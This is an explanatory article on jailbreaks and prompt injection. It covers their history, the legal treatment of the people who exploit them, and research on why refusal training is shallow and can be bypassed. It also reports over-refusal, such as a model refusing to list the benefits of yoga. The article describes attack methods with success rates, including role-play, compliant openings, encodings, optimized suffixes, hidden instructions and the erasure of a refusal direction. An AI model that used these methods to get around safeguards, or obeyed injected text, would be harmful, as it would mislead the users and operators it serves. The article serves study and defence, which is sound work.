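# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection: Why Language Models Are Vulnerable and How the Law Treats the People Who Exploit Them

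## What are jailbreaks and prompt injection?

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT and similar products run on language models, as do many of the assistants in email, search and office software. The companies behind these products train the models to decline certain requests and add filters and account checks. A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to get it to do what those safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions against the intent of the company that runs the product or the person who uses it.

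Jailbreaks and prompt injection both work through text that an attacker types or publishes where a model will come across it. The product acts on that text without anyone having to break into a server, so laws written with break-ins in mind fit these attacks awkwardly.

### From question to answer

A person who types a question into a chatbot sees only part of what the model receives. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, illustrates this with a financial assistant in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The operator, meaning the company that runs the product, uses a system prompt to tell the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The user asks for a firm's net income in a given quarter, gets a figure, then asks about operating cash flow. Before the model answers, the application searches a store of documents, finds two that mention the firm's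 results and adds them to the model's input. The model therefore receives the system prompt, the earlier exchange, the new question and two documents that the user may never have seen. Together, these make up the context window.

The application passes these through a chat template. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Japanese language model, explains that the template encodes a conversation of several turns as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary, mark boundaries such as the start of a user's turn or the end of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. The model has learned from its training examples that text after one marker usually deserves different treatment from text after another, but no separate mechanism enforces the difference.

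The markers are also a matter of convention. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different families of models mark the same role (system, user or tool) with entirely different special tokens. For tasks that consist of an instruction and a text to work on, the PLaMo developers treated the instruction as the user's words and the text as a separate "input", which matched the data they had already trained the model on. They could instead have put the instruction in a higher-level role, like a system prompt, and treated the text as the user's words.

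The model then predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it produces the marker that ends the answer. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that inside the model there is only a next token, with no "data" or "instructions". An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email or a browser. When the model writes an action, the application carries it out and pastes the result back into the sequence. This loop fills the context window with text from outside the conversation.

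Such a system refuses some requests partly because of how its model was trained. After a model has learned to predict text from a vast body of internet data, developers train it further on sample answers and on human judgements about which answers are better. This includes refusal training, which makes the model likely to refuse certain requests. The training changes what the model tends to produce, but does not necessarily remove its ability to answer those requests.

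A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that classifies the user's input or the model's output as harmful or harmless and can end the exchange. Companies also log activity, verify identities and ban accounts. A jailbreak may therefore defeat the model's refusal training but still fail because a filter blocks the answer, or it may succeed and the company may ban the user afterwards.

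### The terms, with harmless examples

Suppose a developer has trained an AI homework tutor to refuse to give the final answer to an exercise. A pupil presents the exercise as a scene in a story, and the tutor gives the answer in a line of dialogue. This is a jailbreak because an ordinary user of the product has got around a restriction on what the model may produce.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the operator's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a translation service in which the developer writes only a one-line request for a translation, and the program attaches whatever the user types. If the user types a new instruction instead of a sentence to translate, the model may follow it. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) uses the example of a translation app made to talk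 like a pirate to argue that an app with no confidential data and no tools can do little damage.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "marmalade". When a reader asks an assistant to summarize the page, the summary ends with that word. The reader didn't write the instruction and may not have seen it, since the page's author can hide text from human readers. David C gives a less innocent example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

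Prompt extraction means getting a product to reveal its system prompt, or other text in the context window that the operator meant to keep from the user. An early example involved a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released in September 2022, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. When a user asked for its initial instructions, the bot posted them, revealing that it had been told to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form. Extraction is often this simple. NIST cites work by Zhang and Ippolito in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of the system prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset.

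### Where the categories overlap

The two terms can overlap because "jailbreak" describes an aim, defeating restrictions on output, while "prompt injection", as Willison uses it, describes a method, in which untrusted text joined to a trusted prompt overrides it. By that definition, a person using a model with no system prompt can jailbreak it but cannot carry out a prompt injection, because there is no trusted prompt to override.

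Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap in many products. Operators write some of their safety rules into the system prompt, as OpenAI did when it connected ChatGPT to the image generator DALL-E 3. A user who overrides those rules has carried out both a direct injection and a jailbreak. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can also use jailbreaking techniques to get past a model's defences against such instructions. Prompt extraction is usually a direct injection meant to reveal the system prompt, though sometimes the user merely asks for it.

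Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison built a tool that answers questions from his own software's documentation, and asked it about the meaning of life. The tool's search retrieved release notes that happened to contain a sample instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the instruction went into the prompt with everything else. The episode was harmless, but it matters for the law, where so much depends on intent, because it shows that an odd output does not prove someone planted an instruction.

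The standard references disagree on how to classify jailbreaks and prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy did the same, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. NIST's 2025 edition places jailbreaks and direct prompt injections side by side under "direct prompting attacks". In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate jailbreaking, injection and prompt leaking by their goals, and complain that other authors use the terms interchangeably.

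The distinction matters to anyone buying a defence. A filter trained to recognize jailbreaks looks for attempts to obtain forbidden content, so it can miss a line in an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures, which is an ordinary request except that it comes from the wrong person. Willison also argued in 2024 that injection was a much more serious problem, because the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, while the damage from an injection depends on what the application can access. The point about jailbreaks has become less true as models have become more capable, but the point about injection still holds.

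Legal writing uses "prompt injection" for several different acts. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, uses it for a user who engineers a prompt to get around content restrictions, and argues that doing so can violate federal hacking law. Most engineers would call this a jailbreak. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a 2026 alert from an American law firm, apply the term to competitors who extract a system prompt and to lawyers who hide text in a court filing. Outside legal writing, the NCSC has also described prompt injection broadly enough to include a user who gets a chatbot to produce something offensive. The claim that "prompt injection is illegal" therefore means very little unless it specifies who wrote the text and whose instructions it overrode.

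### How the names arose

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke, and GPT-3 output the joke, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

Willison wrote about the examples the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website vulnerable to SQL injection builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, such as a username, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked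 extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the designs then in use. He has always said that he named the problem but did not discover it. Around the same time, Perez and Ribeiro studied the weakness more formally and distinguished attacks that hijack an application's goal from attacks that leak its prompt.

Jailbreaks became widely known a little later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) write in *Not what you've signed up for* that many users soon reported ways around its restrictions. Users typically described a hypothetical scenario in which the chatbot had no rules, or told it to simulate a "developer mode". One persona used for this purpose, "Do Anything Now", became well enough known that NIST lists it by name. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-4, was harder to jailbreak but not immune.

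Greshake and colleagues' main contribution was to show that the attacker could be someone other than the user. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the user was the one misusing the system. When a model reads web pages, emails or code on a user's behalf, an outsider can put instructions in that material and so influence the user's assistant without direct access to it. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page could steer the model even if the user couldn't see it. The paper also catalogues what an attacker might do with this control, from stealing data to distorting summaries, and describes injections that could spread between email assistants like a computer worm. Its evidence consists of demonstrations, which establish that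 the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed against ordinary users.

### Four situations that the law treats differently

For a court, the engineering label matters less than who supplied the text and what permission that person had. Four situations need keeping apart.

1. A user bypasses refusals in their own account. The user has a valid login and has accepted the terms of service, the contract with the company, and the exchange may touch nobody else's data. Breach of that contract is the obvious complaint. Kilovaty's theory that the user has also committed a computer crime is a good deal more ambitious.

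2. A user extracts hidden instructions. The login is valid here too, but the user comes away with text that the operator regards as its own. In a 2025 suit in federal court in Massachusetts, the medical information company OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity had used such queries to take its trade secrets. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade-secret claim and rebuilt the case around unauthorized access and business torts. According to Bush and Gray, the dispute was on hold pending mediation in mid-2026, and no court had definitively decided whether extraction by prompt injection is misappropriation of a trade secret or lawful reverse engineering.

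3. An outsider plants instructions for someone else's AI. The planter may have no account with the AI company and no contract with it, and the victim is often the person who asked the assistant for help. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction to the court's AI tool in a petition, in white text on a white background, even though the tool caught it. Job applicants do something similar, if less often than the headlines suggest. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which about 1 percent contained hidden injections, but more than nine in ten of those were invented skills or work history. Hidden commands to the software thus turned up in fewer than one résumé in a thousand.

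4. Someone enters with stolen credentials, or sells a tool for getting past safeguards. In August 2025 Google and its security firm Mandiant disclosed that an intruder had used stolen access keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to reach customer data at more than 700 organizations. The intruder never manipulated Drift's model, so this was neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, and an AI product was simply the door. The seller of a bypass tool may never send a prompt to anyone's model either, which leaves the question of whether supplying the means is itself unlawful.

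## Why can a model that was trained to refuse be talked out of refusing?

A model writes a refusal the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. Let x stand for everything in the context window and y₁, y₂ … yₙ for the tokens of one possible answer. The probability that the model gives exactly that answer is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

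The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given the context and the tokens already written. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. For a request the developer wants the model to decline, the product should then be high for refusals and low for the unwanted answers. The training does not delete anything the model has learned or add a separate mechanism that blocks the answer.

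Further training can undo refusals quickly, which is good evidence for this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta that gave harmful answers to only 1.5 percent of their test requests. They trained it further on 100 harmful questions with answers, and after six updates to the weights it gave harmful answers to 87.9 percent. The test covers eleven kinds of misuse, and a hundred examples could hardly have taught the model all of that, so it must have been able to produce most of those answers already.

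A jailbreak through the chat window changes the prompt, x, but not the model's weights. To work, it has to make some tokens in an unwanted answer more probable, given x and the tokens before them. The main explanations differ over which tokens those are and why refusal training didn't prevent the increase.

### Conflicts and gaps in the training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that researchers still use as a starting point. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user might add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer in a willing tone. A model trained to follow instructions will probably comply, and a refusal then becomes unlikely because refusals rarely follow such openings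 in the text the model learned from.

On this account, the conflict lies in the training objective. The method used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that GPT-4 built on, rewards answers people prefer but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour as a text predictor. More data or a larger model would not remove that trade-off.

The other cause is "mismatched generalization". A model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, then learns to refuse from a much smaller one. It may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual encoding even though its refusal training contained nothing similar. For such an x, the factors stay close to their values before refusal training, so the model answers as if it had never been trained to refuse.

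To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 jailbreak methods, most of them based on the two causes, against GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, and labelled the answers by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. The best single method succeeded on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 84 percent with Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three strongest methods on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96 percent of these with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

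The control conditions are better evidence about causes than these totals. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with a willing opening worked on 22 percent of requests, but telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on only 6 percent. Rules that excluded the usual vocabulary of refusal worked on 25 percent, and the same rules reversed worked on none. So the content of the instructions mattered, not just the oddness of the prompts. As for coverage, one attack that used encoded text worked on 34 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 3 percent to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model was safer against this attack only because it mostly couldn't understand the encoding.

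These results come from models from early 2023, so the percentages are of little use for judging current products. Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data or weights, so they tested their two ideas indirectly, by showing that attacks designed around them succeed. That does not prove the ideas are correct. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate. The hypothesis is less dated than the percentages. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization, while *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both causes as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well enough.

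### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues suspected that refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 percent of the time, and Google's similarly sized Gemma opened with a single phrase 96.7 percent of the time. The researchers then compared each chat model with the base model it was made from. At each token in a set of harmful answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the chat model's probabilities departed from the base model's. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

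An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Take the homework tutor that should never give the final answer to an exercise, and suppose that it opens with a refusal 99 percent of the time. After a refusing opening, it goes on to give the solution once in 1,000 cases. After any other opening it gives the solution nine times in ten, because training hardly touched those later probabilities. The overall chance that a pupil gets the solution is

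0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent, which would look respectable in a test before release. Now a pupil finds a phrasing that cuts the chance of a refusing opening to 20 percent and changes nothing else:

0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72

The training that produced the 99 percent refusal rate mostly affected the first words of the tutor's answer. A pupil could get past it without any trick by asking repeatedly, since a 1 percent chance per attempt gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one solution in 100 independent attempts. If the training had reached further into the answer, so that the tutor gave the solution only 5 percent of the time after a willing opening, the same clever phrasing would succeed in about 4 percent of cases.

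Real models behaved somewhat like the invented tutor. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully in 42.1 percent of test cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 percent. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests on its own, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answer with an apology and a refusal. A base model has already learned that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

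A plausible reason training mainly changes the first words of an answer is that people who write sample answers don't write ones that start to comply and then break off. In the later stage, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, those answers already open with refusals, so the scoring rarely affects how the model would continue after starting to comply.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples, 256 answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary harmless requests and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat a little further. When they gave the model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of test cases that ended in harmful output fell from 42.1 percent before the extra training to 2.8 percent after it. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model's general usefulness dropped only slightly. Against suffixes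 optimized by computer to defeat refusal, the improvement was smaller, with the success rate falling from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on one benchmark and from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on another. Shallow training thus accounts for much of this model's weakness, but not all of it. The detailed comparisons covered two families of small models, and the researchers added the repair to a finished model because Meta had not published its full training process.

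Later work supports the diagnosis but suggests that "a few tokens" is too exact. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, across three models, suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The depth of refusal therefore depends on how developers train the model.

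*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined how much of an answer matters once a compliant opening has defeated refusal. In small open models, Kwon restored an internal signal of harm at different points in the answer and measured how often the models refused. Restoring the signal over the first half brought refusal back to 42 percent, as much as restoring it throughout. Restoring it only at the opening brought refusal back to 9 percent, and restoring it over the second half to 6 percent, even at double strength. The part that matters is therefore early in the answer but considerably longer than a stock opening phrase.

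### A direction inside the model

Kwon's signal of harm comes from a line of research that looks for refusal inside the model instead of in its output. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers.

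In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at different layers and positions and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Erasing that direction from the activations largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

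Removing the direction changed little else. The largest Llama 3 model in the study scored 79.9 percent on a broad test of knowledge before the removal and 79.8 percent after. This suggests that refusal training had added something fairly simple to the model, which fits with how easily Qi and colleagues trained refusal away.

The effect was less uniform on a separate benchmark of 159 harmful requests. After the researchers erased the direction, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model complied with 22.6 percent of the requests when it had its default system prompt and 79.9 percent when it didn't. Qwen models of comparable size complied with around three quarters or more, with or without theirs. At least in the Llama 2 family, then, text in the context window could still produce many refusals without the direction.

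Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, which a chatbot customer does not have, so the experiment alone does not explain how a prompt can work. Arditi and colleagues began to investigate this by testing one optimized suffix on one model, the smallest in their set. The suffix lowered the refusal signal to roughly the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the optimized suffix, the parts of the model that contribute most to the signal shifted from drawing mainly on the tokens of the harmful request to drawing on the suffix. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that this was a single example. They also warned that "refusal direction" was only a label for what the direction does, and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

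Researchers no longer think that a single direction controls refusal. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, lack of ability and vague requests, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much, apparently because the categories share a core and differ mostly in style. Subtracting averages therefore remains a usable way to extract a refusal direction, even though there is more than one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) does this in two open models that Arditi and colleagues had not tested.

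### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the chat template's markers before the answer begins. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the end of the markers. A model "recognizes" harm here only in the sense that its activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

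The two groupings might still reflect the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether they could be separated. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", even though that word sounds like a refusal. The harm direction changed how the model classified the request, while the refusal direction changed how ready it was to decline.

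They could then examine what had failed in successful jailbreaks by using the harm signal at the end of the request as a detector. The table gives the share of these jailbreaks that the detector still classified as harmful.

| Model | Optimized suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
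| Qwen2 Instruct, 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Optimized suffixes nearly always left the model's recognition of harm intact but still defeated refusal. Persuasion, which rewrites the request with an argument for answering it, often weakened recognition as well, and templates did so in one of the three models. The exact percentages depend on where Zhao and colleagues drew the line between harmful and harmless, which they admit was a simple choice, but the differences between columns are too large for that choice alone to explain. Like the suffixes, further training on compliant answers made the model accept harmful requests but hardly changed the harm signal.

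Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where a model's distinction between harmful and benign requests weakens during role-play, a common kind of jailbreak. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in the same fictional frame. They measured how clearly the model distinguished harm by taking the difference in activations within each pair and averaging it over many pairs. In three model families, this difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the markers where the answer begins, and it shrank more when the role-play had overturned a refusal. When the researchers reversed selected internal changes that the role-play had caused, refusals returned, so those changes helped cause the jailbreak. A persona or scenario that had little effect alone could have a large effect when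 combined with another element of the fiction.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harm inside a model becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though it shows up mainly when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore contains information that could make the later tokens of a harmful answer less probable, but this information has too little influence on those probabilities.

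### Whether reasoning changes the picture

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This adds a step to the arithmetic. If z is a possible chain of thought, the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(answer | x, z)

The model may write hundreds of tokens about the request before it replies, so a refusal no longer has to form at the first word of the reply.

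Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its decision to refuse. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, generated five chains of thought for each prompt and drew five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed far more than answers that shared only a prompt, so the text of the reasoning partly determines whether the model refuses.

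The point at which the chain of thought decides the outcome varies between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 prompts per model for which the chain of thought was decisive. In a version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the few-token problem, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the outcome was determined gradually. The two models also differ in size, so we can't conclude from this comparison that training caused the difference.

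Erasing a refusal direction worked less well on these four models than on the older chat models, and typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They took the same DeepSeek-trained Llama and 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused, and pushed its activations away from refusal. When they kept the original chain of thought, the model complied with 39 percent of the requests. With no chain of thought, it complied with 70 percent, so the written reasoning had been supporting the refusal. When the model could write new reasoning under the same push, it complied with 94 percent. With the new reasoning but without the push, it still complied with 48 percent. Refusal in this model depends on both the activations and the text, and each can strengthen or weaken the other.

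Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned reasoning models whose internal refusal signal stays strong throughout their thinking, then drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, and the models comply despite having detected the harm.

So reasoning has made refusal harder to switch off by intervening inside the model, at least in these models, but it has also created new points where refusal can fail. We don't yet know how far this applies to the strongest commercial systems. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them because their developers don't release the weights and, as Yang and colleagues point out, don't show the reasoning in unaltered form.

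### Does one cause explain every jailbreak?

Shallow training is the broadest single explanation. Qi and colleagues present it as a common source of many weaknesses, from attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer to repeated sampling. They don't claim that it explains everything, and nearly a fifth of the optimized suffixes still worked after their own deeper training. Another proposed explanation, that jailbreaks make a request look harmless to the model, seems to fit only some attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' table, many of the successful persuasion attempts removed the harm signal, but nearly all the successful suffixes left it intact.

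Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that looking for a general explanation is a mistake. Different jailbreaks may strengthen or weaken different concepts inside the model, and a jailbreak that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. They therefore explain one jailbreak at a time, by looking for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse. In a Llama chat model, six changes were enough on average, whereas earlier methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20. The changes that restore refusal may not correspond to what the jailbreak did, since there may be several ways to repair the same failure, but explaining jailbreaks individually still fits the evidence better than any single general explanation does.

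These explanations seem to compete partly because they concern different things. Mismatched generalization concerns what the training data left out, shallow refusal concerns which tokens the training changed, and a refusal direction concerns how the model represents the result internally. All three could be true of the same jailbreak. The product of probabilities covers every case, because any successful jailbreak must make an unwanted answer more likely, but for the same reason it can't be used to distinguish one cause from another.

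Because jailbreaks have no single cause, developers can fix one weakness and leave others in place. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to resist harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed in tests by Wei and colleagues. The model even refused a harmless request in the same form. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, some other method worked.

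## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in the text they read?

A jailbreak has to overcome training against a certain kind of answer, but a prompt injection often doesn't, because the model would rightly carry out the same request for someone else. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a school algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants solved it correctly. Models aren't trained to refuse algebra, so this was not a failure of refusal training. The problem was the hidden question's source, since a teacher looking at the page would not have known it was there, let alone asked for the answer.

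### A database can keep commands and data apart

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that has a complete fix. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search the catalogue by author. In the unsafe design, the site pastes the visitor's text into a database command, and only punctuation shows where the name ends. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early, so that the database treats the rest of the text as a command.

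In the safe design, called a parameterised query, the program first sends a command with a gap in it:

SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?

The database interprets this command, which is written in the query language SQL, before it receives a name to look for. The program then supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, and by then the text can't alter the command. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for an author with that command as a name and finds none.

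An application built on a language model can also keep the operator's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page apart, but only until it calls the model. The chat template then joins them into one sequence. If s is the system prompt, u the user's request and d the retrieved document, the model takes an action a with probability

P(a | s, u, d)

When the user asks for a summary of the document d, the document ought to affect what the summary says but not whether the model writes one. The formula doesn't separate these two kinds of influence, so any token in d can raise or lower the probability of any action, including sending an email. A developer can't remove the dependence on d, because a summary that didn't depend on the document would be useless.

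Separating data from instructions is harder in ordinary language than in the catalogue search, where the author's name is always data. A line in an email that asks to move a meeting to Thursday is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but an instruction if the user has told the assistant to deal with the morning's messages. Nobody can label the line in advance, because its role depends on what the user meant.

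David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. In the NCSC post, David C prefers the computer security idea of a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises operators to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. The post also cites with approval a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

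David C calls the chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection only "good", and his caution is justified because a model might learn to respect a boundary even if nothing enforces it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the chat template already supplies the information a model needs to do this. Only the template can put special tokens into the sequence. If a web page contains the written name of one, the software converts it into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role named there, and a two-layer network is enough for that.

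### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, OpenAI began training models to prioritize instructions according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every instruction runs with full control of the machine. Operating systems deal with this by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposed doing the same for instructions, ranking the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above web pages and other tool output.

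A model that ignored everything from the lower levels would be safe but hardly usable. A car sales assistant set up by a system prompt, for example, should still speak Spanish when a customer asks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed these at different levels and trained the model to satisfy all of them. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, and used a second model, rewarded for misleading the first, to write examples.

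This improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63 percent on the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

Two years later the ranking had four levels: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes further training on deliberately simple conflicts. For example, a higher-ranked message might allow only "Yes" or "No" while a lower-ranked one calls for something else, so that a short program can check the result. On a test of conflicts between developer and user, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86, and a measure of how much people liked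 its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. At 0.95, the model still resolves one conflict in twenty incorrectly, and an attacker can choose which conflict to present.

Language models are worse at resisting contradictory instructions in text from tools than those from users. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time when a user contradicted it, but followed the user's request only 69.6 percent of the time when text from a tool contradicted it. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt helped some models a lot and others not at all. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent on the tool conflicts, while one large Qwen model stayed at about 5 percent.

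The type of injected instruction mattered as well. The models resisted about 80 percent of attempts to make them disclose information, but only about half of the attempts to change the language or format of their answers. If they had judged instructions by their source alone, these rates should have been similar, because all the instructions came from a tool. They seem to have relied partly on whether a request looked dangerous, and a model that does this will miss an injection that looks innocent.

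Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every tool conflict in the benchmark, so a model can behave almost perfectly on a fixed set of injections. But McCauley and colleagues generated the injections from templates, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting an injection until it works.

Even a model that always obeyed the ranking could misjudge whom to trust. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current methods assign trust through a few role labels fixed during training, although a single message can contain several instructions. An assistant that fetches one email from the user's manager and another from a stranger receives both under the same label, tool output.

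### How models infer who is speaking

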